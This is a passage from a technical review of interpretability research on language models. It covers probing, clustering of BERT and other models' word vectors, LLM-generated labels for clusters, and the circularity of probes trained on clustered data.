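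A tag set can also leave out a distinction the model makes. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on UD trees and applied them to questions like these.

| Question | UD distance between "him"/"he" and "eat"/"ate" | Distance according to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | 1 | Baseline |
| What did she expect him to eat? | 1 | Longer |
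| What did she think he ate? | 1 | Shorter |

The pattern appeared in most layers of all 13 models, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters. The changes were modest, roughly 0.1 to 0.5 against a baseline of 2 to 3. Chen and Chin explain them with a theory from generative grammar in which "he ate" forms a closed unit (a phase) but "him to eat" does not form the same kind of unit.

Two surface differences could together produce the same pattern. The word "to" separates the pair in the second question, and "he" in the third can only be a subject. To rule out such explanations, Chen and Chin replaced the activations of the main verb with those of a verb that takes another type of clause, and left the words of the clause unchanged. Their theory predicts that this will move the distance between "he" and "ate" in the opposite direction from the distance between "what" and "he". That happened in 8 of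 the 13 models, which gives the phase account some support but does not establish it. Whether or not that account is right, the probe responded to a difference that was missing from its training labels, and Chen and Chin found it because they used a linguistic theory to decide where to look.

### Coarse labels and neuron rankings

Labels also affect neuron rankings. The Penn Treebank tags both "often" and "quickly" as RB (adverb). Suppose a model has one neuron for adverbs of frequency, one for adverbs of manner, and a third that is slightly more active on adverbs of both types. The first three rows of the table give invented average activations. The remaining rows give the differences between averages, the measure Probeless uses.

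| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency adverbs ("often") | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Manner adverbs ("quickly") | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Other words | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| All adverbs minus other words | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Frequency adverbs minus other words | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Manner adverbs minus other words | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

With equal numbers of each type, adverbs average 0.5 on every neuron. Neurons 1 and 2 therefore tie at the top for the label "adverb", and a researcher would probably call both adverb neurons. The finer labels give each its own concept. They also rank neuron 3, the only one of the three that responds to adverbs in general, above neuron 2 for frequency and above neuron 1 for manner.

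The coarse ranking also depends on the mix of words in the corpus. If 90% of the adverbs are adverbs of manner, the averages for all adverbs become 0.18, 0.82 and 0.5, and the differences become 0.08, 0.72 and 0.1. Neuron 1 now comes last, although the model is the same.

Finer labels help only if the researcher ranks neurons separately for each label. Adding up the differences over all pairs of the three groups gives neurons 1 and 2 a score of 1.6 each, so a single ranking for the whole tag set would tie them again. Someone also has to think of dividing adverbs by frequency and manner.

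### Hidden classes in a yes-or-no task

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, looked for such divisions without specifying them. Their method, latent subclass learning, gives a probe a simple question, such as whether a phrase names an entity, and lets it divide the positive answers into classes of its own. An ordinary linear probe would compute one score for "yes". This one has $N$ weight vectors $W_1, \dots, W_N$, one for each hidden class, and combines their scores:

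$$P(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{W_i \cdot h}\Big),$$

where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns a score into a probability. Suppose there are two classes, and a phrase scores 2 for the first and −1 for the second. The sum is 7.39 + 0.37 = 7.76, its logarithm is 2.05, and the probability of "yes" is 0.89. The phrase belongs to the first class because its score there is higher. Training checks only the answer to the question, so no label tells the probe what the classes should be.

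With its original loss, the probe tends to put nearly every example in a few classes. Michael and colleagues therefore allowed 32 classes and added two terms to the loss. One rewards using all the classes about equally often across a batch of examples, and the other rewards assigning each example clearly to one class. For named entities in BERT-large, the two terms raised the effective number of classes in use (a measure that gives little weight to rare classes) from 2.9 to 7.0, compared with 9.7 for the human labels. The probe's accuracy on the original question fell from 96% to 88%.

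ELMo's classes matched the human label for persons with an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for BERT's. BERT's matched dates better, with 0.70 against 0.38. Neither model's classes matched events, laws or languages, which all scored 0.03 or less. The human annotation separates cardinal numbers such as "three" from ordinals such as "third", but both models' classes grouped cardinals up to about seven with the ordinals and put larger cardinals elsewhere.

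For semantic roles, BERT's vectors produced the equivalent of 18.7 classes, about twice the 8.7 in the PropBank annotation. Examples labelled Arg0 fell into many fairly pure classes. This fits the comparison of the three role inventories, since a numbered role covers different things for different verbs.

Since nothing in training singles out people, a class that consists almost entirely of people is good evidence that ELMo's vectors set them apart. The absence of a class is much weaker evidence that the vectors lack a distinction, because the method can miss structure that is there, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge. The probe's task also limits which classes it finds, because recognising names of entities doesn't require dividing up verbs.

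### Clustering BERT's word vectors

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, grouped the vectors directly, without first choosing a property to test for. They took 250,000 sentences of news text, containing about 5 million words, and kept about 210,000 of those words after discarding function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. They ran the sentences through the 12-layer BERT and saved each remaining word's vector at every layer. Where the tokeniser had split a word, they averaged the vectors of its pieces.

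The clustering is hierarchical. At the start every word occurrence is a cluster of its own, and the algorithm repeatedly merges two clusters. It chooses the pair by Ward's criterion, which keeps the total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster's average as small as possible. Merging clusters $A$ and $B$, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ members and averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, increases this total by

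$$\Delta(A, B) = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_A + n_B}\, \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2.$$

If the averages are 2 apart, the criterion's value is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 = 2$ for merging two single words and $50 \times 4 = 200$ for merging two clusters of 100 words. Large clusters therefore tend not to merge unless they are very close. Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 clusters per layer, an average of about 210 occurrences per cluster.

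Because BERT's vectors depend on context, a word can end up in several clusters. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), which uses the same procedure to explain a classifier's predictions, "trump" appears in different clusters depending on the sentence.

Annotators then looked at 279 randomly chosen clusters from BERT's last layer, each shown as a word cloud with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 of the clusters (87%) to be meaningful. They started without a list of labels and added a new one whenever no existing label fitted. The labels have levels, as in `SEM:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey`, and a cluster can have several labels. The annotators also considered whether a cluster and its nearest neighbour in the hierarchy would make a meaningful group together, and judged that 142 of 187 pairs would. For example, a cluster of American rock bands and one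 of British rock bands could combine into a cluster of rock bands.

The result was 174 labels, of which 152 were about meaning, 11 about spelling, 10 about word form and one about position in the sentence. Many were much narrower than any standard tag. For example, two neighbouring clusters contained decimal numbers, but one had percentages ("9.6 percent") and the other sums of money ("9.6 billion Euros"). The Penn Treebank tags all of these numbers as CD, for cardinal number. There were also separate groups for land, sea and flying animals.

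This richness in names and topics probably comes partly from which words were kept in the data. Function words and common words had been removed, so they could not form clusters, and the news text that remained contains a high proportion of names.

### From clusters to a dataset

To get more labelled examples, Dalvi and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to assign new words to the annotated clusters. Assigning each word to the cluster with the nearest average had worked less well, because the clusters have irregular shapes. The classifier's precision was 75% on held-out data, so they kept only assignments with a probability of at least 0.97. They applied it to 2 million more sentences to produce the BERT ConceptNet dataset, which has 997,195 labelled words, or about 5,700 per label.

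Researchers can use such a dataset for probing and neuron analysis like any other set of tags. In a preliminary test, Dalvi and colleagues ranked BERT's neurons (here, hidden-state dimensions) by the weights of a linear probe. They needed 19 neurons for the label "Muslim names" and 74 for the semantic tag PER, which covers all persons. They take this as a sign that finer labels pick out more specialised neurons, as in the adverb example. But the two tasks also differ in other ways, since the probe for Muslim names only had to separate 2,748 examples from an equal number of others, while PER is one of 73 tags.

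A label that describes a cluster can be wrong for individual words in it. One cluster contained "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", and Dalvi and colleagues cite it as evidence of bias. It also included "housekeeping" from a headline that praised the good housekeeping of welfare staff without indicating anyone's sex. A label for feminine roles is informative about which words BERT groups together, but it would be false as an annotation of that headline.

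### Matching clusters with existing tags

Dalvi and colleagues could annotate only the last layer by hand, so for the rest they returned to ready-made tags. They tagged all the words automatically and counted a cluster as matching a tag if at least 90% of its words had that tag. In the last layer, 30% of the clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, 23% a type of capitalisation, 10% a semantic tag and 9% a CCG supertag. Merging the part-of-speech tags into nine broad classes raised the part-of-speech share to 50%.

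The test measures how much of a cluster falls under a tag, not how much of the tag the cluster covers. The cluster of percentages counts as a match for CD even though CD covers far more than percentages, so a match doesn't mean that the cluster and the tag are the same concept. Clusters fail the test when they mix words with different tags. One contained singular and plural nouns for foods and plants, which the Penn Treebank splits between NN and NNS. BERT's clusters therefore often cover a narrower range of meanings than the tags but a wider range of grammatical forms.

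Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, turned this comparison into a method called ConceptX and applied it to seven models with 12 layers each. If $C$ is the set of distinct words in a cluster and $Z$ the set of words with a certain tag, the two align when

$$\frac{|C \cap Z|}{|C|} \ge 0.9.$$

The formula in the paper divides by the number of words in $Z$ instead. A cluster of 50 nouns would then match "noun" only if it contained 90% of all the nouns in the data. The formula is probably a mistake, because Sajjad and colleagues count a cluster containing only "good" and "great" as a match for "adjective", which makes sense only if they divide by the size of the cluster.

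The table gives the percentage of clusters that aligned, averaged over layers. "Any label" includes the tags as well as capitalisation, suffixes and other letter sequences, WordNet and LIWC. The coarse versions merge related part-of-speech and semantic tags.

| Model | Any label | Any label, coarse | Part of speech | Part of speech, coarse | Semantic tag | Semantic tag, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
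| BERT, cased | 47.2 | 61.5 | 13 | 42 | 7 | 15 |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4 | 63.6 | 16 | 43 | 9 | 18 |
| RoBERTa | 50.1 | 62.9 | 18 | 43 | 10 | 20 |
| ALBERT | 51.6 | 64.0 | 17 | 42 | 9 | 17 |
| XLNet | 43.6 | 55.3 | 17 | 39 | 10 | 18 |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0 | 77.7 | 26 | 53 | 16 | 26 |
| XLM-R | 72.4 | 81.0 | 24 | 47 | 11 | 21 |

Sajjad and colleagues suggest that multilingual BERT and XLM-R align best because training on many languages forces them to learn more linguistic properties. But many of the models' matches are trivial. Both models split words into many short pieces, and up to 48% of clusters aligned with a shared sequence of letters. The models' higher figures for parts of speech are better evidence.

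The 13% figure for cased BERT is less than half the 30% that Dalvi and colleagues found for the same model. They measured only the last layer, whereas ConceptX averages over all layers. The percentage also depends on which words are selected, and the two studies selected them differently. ConceptX discarded words that occurred fewer than ten times, while the earlier study discarded words that occurred more than ten times.

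The layer at which meaning appears also depends on the labels, much as the layers for semantic roles changed with the inventory. Clusters that matched WordNet and LIWC categories were most common in the lowest layers, while clusters that matched semantic tags were most common in the middle and upper layers. Semantic tags take the sentence into account, but WordNet and LIWC, as used here, give a word the same label in every sentence, so they fit best where the vectors contain little context.

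### Clusters with mixed membership

Many of the remaining clusters contain words with several different tags. One has place names and the adjectives formed from them, and another has past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with similar meanings. A person who has to choose a single tag for such a cluster will describe only part of it.

Sajjad and colleagues counted how many part-of-speech tags it took to cover 90% of a cluster's words. In cased BERT, 13% of clusters needed one tag, 11% needed two and 14% needed three. Three or fewer tags were enough for a majority of clusters only in multilingual BERT (60%) and XLM-R (65%). The share in the other five models ranged from 38% to 45%, yet Sajjad and colleagues conclude that combinations of up to three tags explain a majority of the clusters. A list of three tags also doesn't capture the meaning that the verbs in the second example share, which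 may be the real reason they were clustered together.

The annotators of BERT ConceptNet could record several properties of a cluster at once, for instance that its words are hyphenated adjectives, end in "-year-old" and give an age. This is more accurate than a single tag, but it doesn't show which properties brought the words together. If a cluster matches a tag at the 90% threshold, up to a tenth of its words receive a label that doesn't apply to them.

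### The number of clusters

There is no natural number of clusters, and the results depend on the number chosen. Sajjad and colleagues tried two standard methods for finding the best one. The first kept pointing to more clusters, many with fewer than five words, and the second pointed to just ten. They tried numbers from 200 to 1,600 and settled on 1,000 as a compromise. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) used 400 clusters with the same algorithm.

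Small clusters make alignment look better than it is. Suppose 60% of the words in the data are nouns and the clusters are random. A cluster of two words then has a 36% chance of consisting only of nouns, while a cluster of 20 has a 0.4% chance of containing at least 18 nouns. Dividing the same words into more clusters makes the clusters smaller on average, which raises the percentage of matches even if the clusters are no better. Sajjad and colleagues repeated their analysis with 600 clusters and found similar trends across layers. This supports their claims about which layers match which labels, but not any particular percentage in the table.

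*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and so doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. The user must still choose a minimum cluster size.

### The memory limit

Hierarchical clustering compares every vector with every other, so doubling the number of words quadruples the memory needed. For 200,000 vectors there are about 20 billion pairs, and Dalvi and colleagues put the memory requirement at 400 gigabytes. This is why they and Sajjad and colleagues worked with so few words and had to decide which to leave out.

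In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared the method with two that need less computation, using vectors from Qwen2.5-3B. The first, K-means, starts with a fixed number of centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The second, their own, trains a small network to rebuild each vector from the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. Vectors that share an entry form a concept.

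| Method | Largest run | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical clustering | 200,000 words | 229 GB |
| K-means | 500,000 words | 17.5 GB |
| Codebook | 500,000 words | 2.5 GB |

Hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 words and failed beyond 200,000. The other two took less than ten minutes for 500,000.

The codebook and K-means seem to lose little quality compared with hierarchical clustering. Yu and colleagues removed the direction of the concept assigned to a classifier's decision and measured how much the model's confidence changed, assuming that a better concept matters more to the prediction. In nine comparisons with RoBERTa, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, the codebook had the largest effect six times, K-means three times and hierarchical clustering never, though the differences were often small. When language models ranked the concepts for quality, the order varied across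 datasets and models, and hierarchical clustering sometimes came first. Hierarchical clustering limited the early studies to about 200,000 words, so later work can avoid that limit by using another method.

### Agreement between annotators

The finding that 87% of BERT's clusters are meaningful depends on the annotators' judgement. Dalvi and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

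$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. On whether a cluster was meaningful, the average agreement was 92% and kappa was 0.61. The gap between the two numbers arises because almost every answer was "yes", which implies an agreement of about 79% by chance alone. By the usual convention, 0.61 counts as substantial.

However, this kappa compares each of the three annotators with the final, consolidated answer instead of with the other annotators. Since the final answer came from their own judgements, the kappa is probably higher than it would be between annotators. It also covers only the two yes-or-no questions. Dalvi and colleagues give no measure of agreement on the clusters' names, and two people could agree that a cluster is meaningful but name it differently.

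A group of unrelated words can also look meaningful. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' test, 14% of the random samples of sentences did. Dalvi and colleagues report no such baseline. If the rate were similar for their clusters, most of the 243 would still be real, but it could well be different for word clouds.

The annotation software may have influenced the names people gave to clusters. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes a platform that suggests labels by aligning each cluster with existing tags, so that people don't have to name familiar concepts again. An annotator who sees the suggestion "adjective" may not look as hard for a more specific label, even though clustering was meant to avoid relying on such tags. *ConceptX* also credits the BERT ConceptNet labels to six linguists, while the original paper mentions three annotators.

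Nobody has labelled a whole model this way. The 279 clusters are about a quarter of those in one layer, and BERT has 12 layers plus the starting vectors. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) reports 500 clusters labelled by hand for models of computer code, and describes the work as labour-intensive and hard to scale. Some researchers now use language models to name the clusters. *Beyond Linear Concepts* does this but treats the names only as hypotheses.

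## Labelling clusters with a language model

The linguists who named BERT's clusters labelled only about a quarter of the clusters in one layer. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, used ChatGPT to label clusters in every layer of five models. They then used the labelled clusters to train probes and rank neurons, which earlier studies could do only for properties that someone had already annotated.

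### 39,000 labelled clusters

Mousi and colleagues started from 250,000 sentences of news text and kept 25,000 distinct words, with ten occurrences of each. They ran the sentences through BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, XLNet and XLM-R, each of which has 13 layers, counting the embedding layer. In every layer, they used hierarchical clustering to divide the 250,000 word vectors into 600 clusters, for a total of 39,000 across the five models.

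For each cluster, ChatGPT received a list of the words and an instruction to give a short label that best describes them. The prompt contained no examples of good labels, and it left out the sentences the words came from because including them would have cost more. A list with "Jordan", "Chelsea" and "Florence" could therefore be a cluster of first names or places, and ChatGPT had only the other words on the list to help it decide which.

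The collection is called Transformers Concept-Net. According to *What is this Dataset?*, the Qatar Computing Research Institute's download page, the files contain the sentences, the clusters and their labels, so other researchers can check the labels. Examples include "Political Figures" in layer 9 of ALBERT and "Geographic Locations in California" in layer 12 of BERT. The collection has fewer than 39,000 different concepts, because Mousi and colleagues clustered every layer separately and the same group of words can appear in neighbouring layers and in several models.

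### How people rated the names

Mousi and colleagues tested ChatGPT's labels on 269 clusters from BERT ConceptNet that already had human labels. Raters saw each cluster as a word cloud with sample sentences. They found 90.7% of ChatGPT's labels acceptable, and 75.1% of those also accurate, so about 68% of all the labels passed both tests. ChatGPT's label was as good as or better than the human one in 75.5% of cases and worse in 21.6% (58 clusters).

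The comparison with human labels may make ChatGPT's labels look better than they are. The human labels are strings of category names, whereas ChatGPT wrote ordinary phrases. Raters could easily tell the two apart, and some may have preferred ChatGPT's labels because they were more pleasant to read.

The ratings also don't directly measure the quality of the 39,000 labels, because the 269 clusters come from Dalvi and colleagues' clustering of BERT's last layer. The clusters in Transformers Concept-Net are about twice as large on average, so their members may have less in common. These clusters also come from all layers, and the lower layers tend to group words by spelling, as XLM-R often does. If ChatGPT is worse at naming such clusters than at naming topics, the ratings will overstate its accuracy on the full collection.

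### Where the labels went wrong

Mousi and colleagues examined the 58 clusters for which the human label was better. They attributed 18 of these cases either to filters that blocked sensitive content or to the cluster's words sharing a form or grammatical role rather than a meaning.

The content filters are especially a problem for research on bias. Mousi and colleagues could not get a label for a cluster of racial slurs in a model for detecting hate speech. Researchers looking for prejudice in a model need these clusters, which are the ones most likely to be missing from the results. Using a language model without such filters would avoid this, at least in principle.

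Adding ten sentences to the prompt improved the label for 11 of the other 40 clusters. With the sentences, ChatGPT correctly changed the label of one cluster of numbers from "Numerical Data" to "Cricket Scores". The sentences did not help with a cluster that people had labelled as rock bands and artists in the US. Neither the first two causes nor missing context explains the remaining 29 clusters, which are half of all those on which ChatGPT did worse.

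ChatGPT may also label clusters whose words have nothing in common. The original annotators had considered 26 of the 269 clusters meaningless, and ChatGPT labelled 21 of those. Mousi and colleagues count this as a success and attribute it to ChatGPT's skill at processing large amounts of text. It may have recognised connections the annotators missed, since it has read far more than any of them. However, a prompt that asks for a label encourages ChatGPT to give one even when the words are unrelated. The 21 labels are hard to interpret without knowing how often it invents a connection, which could be tested by giving it random lists of words from the same corpus.

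### A preference for meaning over grammar

ChatGPT described 85.5% of the clusters by their meaning, while people did so for 68.4%. People more often noticed that a cluster consisted of abbreviations, words with the same part of speech, or words from the same position in the sentence. Sentence position is impossible to see from a list of words. ChatGPT probably noticed the other two patterns less often because it was instructed to describe the words, which most readers would also take as a question about what the words mean.

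This bias would distort comparisons between layers, which are one of the main uses of such a collection. If a researcher counted the labels in each layer to find where semantic clusters start to replace grammatical ones, some grammatical clusters would be counted as semantic, and the change would seem to happen in an earlier layer than it does.

A different prompt can reduce the problem. Mousi and colleagues tried prompts aimed at lexical properties and at parts of speech. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* prompts the model for any "semantic, structural, lexical and topical relation" and then for the most prominent one, so a cluster whose words share both a suffix and a topic will probably still be described by only one of them.

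The same weakness appeared in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, where GPT-4o labelled clusters from models of computer code such as CodeBERT. An expert compared its labels with those of undergraduates who knew Java, and preferred GPT-4o's semantic tags in 83.2% of cases but its syntactic labels in only 38.4%. The expert could also answer that the two were the same, so GPT-4o's syntactic labels were not necessarily worse in all the remaining cases. With an improved prompt, 95.8% of GPT-4o's labels were acceptable.

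Context also mattered for labelling. When given only a list of tokens, GPT-4o labelled a cluster around the symbol "<" as an opening bracket, although the symbol marked a type constraint in the code. The improved prompt included lines of code, a few worked examples, and rules for telling apart commonly confused uses, such as brackets that call a function and brackets that group terms.

For syntax, a parser was a better source of labels than either GPT-4o or the students, because it can work out the grammatical role of every token in a program. The study used one to label clusters in which at least 90% of the tokens had the same role, which covered 328 of 350 clusters in the last layer of CodeBERT. Parsers for natural language are less reliable, but existing taggers could still label the clusters they fit, and a language model could describe what the words mean.

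Letting a model word its labels freely creates some extra work. The code study produced 1,724 different labels, many presumably variants of one another, and reduced them by hand to 43 standard tags. It gave this list to the annotating model, which makes the labels easier to count but brings back a fixed tag set. Twenty-one clusters fitted none of the roles and were left under "Unclear Behavioral Role". The study names Gemini 2.0 Flash as the model that annotated the clusters, but the expert rated labels from GPT-4o, so the 95.8% may not apply to the final dataset.

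### Names for clusters in larger models

The five models in Transformers Concept-Net are small by current standards. *Beyond Linear Concepts* applied machine labelling to two larger ones, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It had a language model name each cluster and also classify it as syntactic, semantic, mixed or unclear.

| | Semantic | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.7% | 45.1% |
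| Qwen3-8B | 39.8% | 53.2% |

These shares are far from ChatGPT's 85.5%. One reason is probably that the annotator was given "syntactic" as a possible answer. Another is that *Beyond Linear Concepts* sampled 100,000 token positions from running text, where words like "the" and "of" are very common, whereas Mousi and colleagues took ten occurrences of each word however common it was. The two studies therefore can't show whether larger models organise words more by grammar than BERT does.

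In both models, the share of syntactic clusters stayed fairly high through the first half or two thirds of the layers and then fell, while mixed clusters became more common. This partly agrees with Tenney and colleagues' probing results for BERT, though the later layers of these models add meaning to grammar more than they replace grammar with meaning. The percentages cover only part of the text, because the clustering method leaves out tokens outside dense regions. It assigned a median of 45% of tokens to clusters, and only about 40% in later layers.

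The annotator also judged whether a cluster was best explained by its own tokens or by the tokens that came next. For example, a cluster might contain many different words that are all likely to come before a number. A language model given only the word list could not name such a cluster correctly. These cases seem to be rare by this annotator's account. The following token was never the whole explanation, and it was part of the explanation for 6.6% of the clusters in Llama and 3.7% in Qwen, mostly in later layers.

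*Beyond Linear Concepts* also used the names to check a comparison of two versions of Llama-3.1-8B from successive stages of further training. An algorithm paired clusters that grouped the same tokens in similar ways. At layer 14 the paired names mostly made sense together, but at layer 15 the algorithm paired "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols". Either the pairing or one of the names must be wrong, but it is impossible to tell which from the names alone.

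### Probes for named clusters

A named cluster can supply training data for a probe. To probe for "Spanish male names", Mousi and colleagues used the words in that cluster as positive examples and trained a linear probe to tell their vectors from those of other words. For the 17 BERT concepts in the paper's main text, accuracy was between 0.94 and 1.00, and selectivity between 0.06 and 0.29. Selectivity is accuracy minus the accuracy on random labels, which the last column shows for seven of the concepts.

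| ChatGPT's name for the cluster | Accuracy | Selectivity | Accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Islamic Terminology | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Football team names and stadiums | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Female names and titles | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Names of people and places in the Middle East | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| Spanish male names | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
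| Sports commentary terms | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Mousi and colleagues conclude that BERT learns concepts that may not match the categories people have defined. They suggest using probes for these concepts to look for bias or to find where a model stores a concept before editing it. The range of concepts is an improvement on earlier probing, since it includes some that no standard tag set labels, such as football stadiums, but the probes' accuracies are much weaker evidence than they look.

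### The circle

The clusters come from the same kind of vectors that the probe then classifies. This is a problem because clustering groups vectors that are close to each other, which should make them easy for a probe to separate from the rest.

For two clusters this follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the clusters have averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, and that each vector $h$ belongs to the nearer one. Then $h$ is in cluster $A$ when

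$$\lVert h - \mu_A \rVert^2 < \lVert h - \mu_B \rVert^2, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad 2(\mu_A - \mu_B)\cdot h > \lVert \mu_A \rVert^2 - \lVert \mu_B \rVert^2.$$

The right-hand condition is a linear probe with weights $2(\mu_A - \mu_B)$, so a perfect probe exists whatever the words are. Hierarchical clusters have less regular shapes, and separating one cluster from 599 others is harder than separating two. But with 768 dimensions and only a few hundred examples, a linear probe has a lot of freedom to fit a boundary.

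A probe can reach high accuracy even if the data contain no natural groups. Suppose each word's vector is a single number, and these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An algorithm that has to make two clusters will split them at about 0.5. A probe trained on the two halves will then classify new words almost perfectly, although the cut is arbitrary. Selectivity doesn't show that the cut is arbitrary either. A probe trained on random labels for each word can only guess on new words and is right about half the time, so the arbitrary cut has a selectivity of about 0.5.

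BERT's clusters may still be meaningful. A grouping like "Spanish male names" is unlikely to arise by chance, and the evidence for it is that people or ChatGPT could recognise what the words had in common. The probe adds little evidence, because it would probably have done well on a meaningless cluster too.

The same kind of classifier is unobjectionable when researchers use it only to assign a new token to an existing cluster, so that the cluster can help explain a prediction. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* and the code study both use logistic regression this way, and neither treats its accuracy as evidence that the model has learned a concept. In the code study, three annotators found that the most important token alone indicated a program's language in 24.3% of cases, and that the cluster helped in a further 37.0%. The annotators also read a language model's explanation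 of the cluster, so some of that help may have come from the explanation.

### The negative examples

The difficulty of a probe's task depends on the negative examples it must distinguish from the concept. Mousi and colleagues trained their probes with NeuroX, a software toolkit for probing and neuron analysis. Given a list of words, NeuroX can label every occurrence of those words in a text as positive and every other word in the same sentences as negative. It can then randomly sample as many negatives as there are positives.

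The sizes of the probes' datasets suggest that Mousi and colleagues used this procedure. Every dataset has an even number of examples, as it would if the two classes were equally large. Each is also more than twice the size of its cluster, so the positive examples must include occurrences of the cluster's words that are not in the cluster itself.

If so, the probe for "Spanish male names" mostly had to distinguish names like "Carlos" from words like "yesterday" and "of". A probe that detected people's names in general would do very well at this. If a tenth of the random negatives were also people's names, it would get all the positives and 90% of the negatives right, for an accuracy of 0.95, which is the published figure. Showing that BERT separates Spanish names from other names would require negatives that include Italian and Portuguese names.

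Labelling by word also applies a cluster's label to occurrences of the word outside the cluster. If an occurrence of "Chelsea" is in the cluster of football teams, a person named Chelsea is labelled as a football team too. These extra positives make the procedure slightly less circular, since they were not in the cluster, but they introduce errors.

It also changes what selectivity measures. Real part-of-speech tags depend partly on context, but here both the real and the random labels depend only on the word. Each word occurs ten times in the clustering data, so the probe can succeed on both tasks by memorising words unless all occurrences of a word are kept in the same set, either training or test. For names of people and places in the Middle East, the probe got 91% of the random labels right. The selectivity of six points shows only that the real positives were slightly easier to learn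 than a random set of words.

### Seventeen kinds of adverb

Mousi and colleagues also used the Probeless method to rank neurons, here meaning hidden-state dimensions. They found 17 clusters of adverbs in a BERT model fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging, while the Penn Treebank has four adverb tags. They compared the ten highest-ranked neurons for adverbs as a whole with the ten highest-ranked for each adverb cluster, and did the same for nouns, adjectives and numbers. An overlap of 0.4 in the table means that four of the ten neurons were the same.

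| Broad concept | Clusters | Average overlap | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 17 | 0.36 | Frequency 0.40; frequency and manner 0.30; degree/intensity 0.30 |
| Nouns | 13 | 0.28 | Activities and objects 0.60; industries/sectors 0.60; professions 0.10 |
| Adjectives | 17 | 0.21 | Quality/appropriateness 0.40; product attributes 0.30; comparatives 0.30 |
| Numbers | 17 | 0.23 | Prices 0.50; quantities 0.10; monetary values 0.10 |

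They take this as evidence that the neurons for a broad concept are spread among the neurons for its narrower versions. They hope that finer rankings will allow finer edits, such as changing how a model treats adverbs of time without affecting adverbs of manner, but they did not test any.

The overlap is certainly more than chance. If all the neurons come from one layer, two random sets of ten out of 768 would have $10 \times 10 / 768 = 0.13$ neurons in common on average, compared with 2.1 to 3.6 in the table. But chance is too low a bar, because every adverb of frequency is also an adverb. If $\delta_k$ is the difference between the average vector of cluster $k$ and the average of other words, and cluster $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $n$ adverbs, then the difference for adverbs as a whole is

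$$\delta = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\delta_k.$$

Probeless ranks neurons by these differences, so the ranking for the broad concept is partly made out of the rankings it is compared with.

A rough calculation suggests how much overlap shared words produce by themselves. Suppose there are 17 clusters of equal size, and their differences from other words are unrelated to each other and normally distributed. Each cluster's differences then correlate with those of the broad concept at $1/\sqrt{17} = 0.24$, which gives an average of 0.3 to 0.5 shared neurons in the top ten. This is more than chance but far below the 3.6 observed for adverbs. Shared words alone therefore probably don't explain the result, and the adverb clusters must differ from other words in similar ways.

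There are two likely reasons for that. The model may have neurons for adverbs in general, which would be unsurprising because its training included a part-of-speech tag for adverbs. Or a few neurons may have such large activations that Probeless ranks them highly for almost any concept, as it did with neuron 3 in the earlier example of plural nouns. Comparing the top neurons for adverbs with those for clusters of nouns would help to distinguish these explanations, since neurons with large activations would rank highly for both. It would also help to leave out a cluster's own words when computing the ranking for the broad concept.

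The names are also open to doubt. Mousi and colleagues write that the model puts adverbs of frequency, such as "rarely", in a different cluster from adverbs of manner, such as "quickly". Yet ChatGPT called one cluster "frequency and manner", another "frequency" and a third "manner and opinion". Among the number clusters, "prices" and "monetary values" sound like the same concept, but one shares five of its top ten neurons with numbers in general and the other shares one. The two clusters may differ in a way the names don't express, or the neuron rankings may be unstable. Either way, a researcher who chose between the two by name could end up editing quite different neurons.

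### Ways out of the circle

The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) defines a concept as a human-understandable description of a pattern a model has learned to represent. A labelled cluster fails this definition if the pattern isn't real or the description doesn't fit it. A probe trained and tested on the cluster's own words cannot detect either failure.

The most direct remedy is to label new text from the name alone. A researcher would give the cluster's name to an annotator who has not seen the words in the cluster. The annotator would mark every word in a new text that fits the name, including words that did not occur in the clustering data. A probe trained on the cluster should then pick out the marked words and reject words that almost fit. If the probe for "Football team names and stadiums" recognised the English clubs in the new text but missed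 the Brazilian ones, for example, the name would be too broad.

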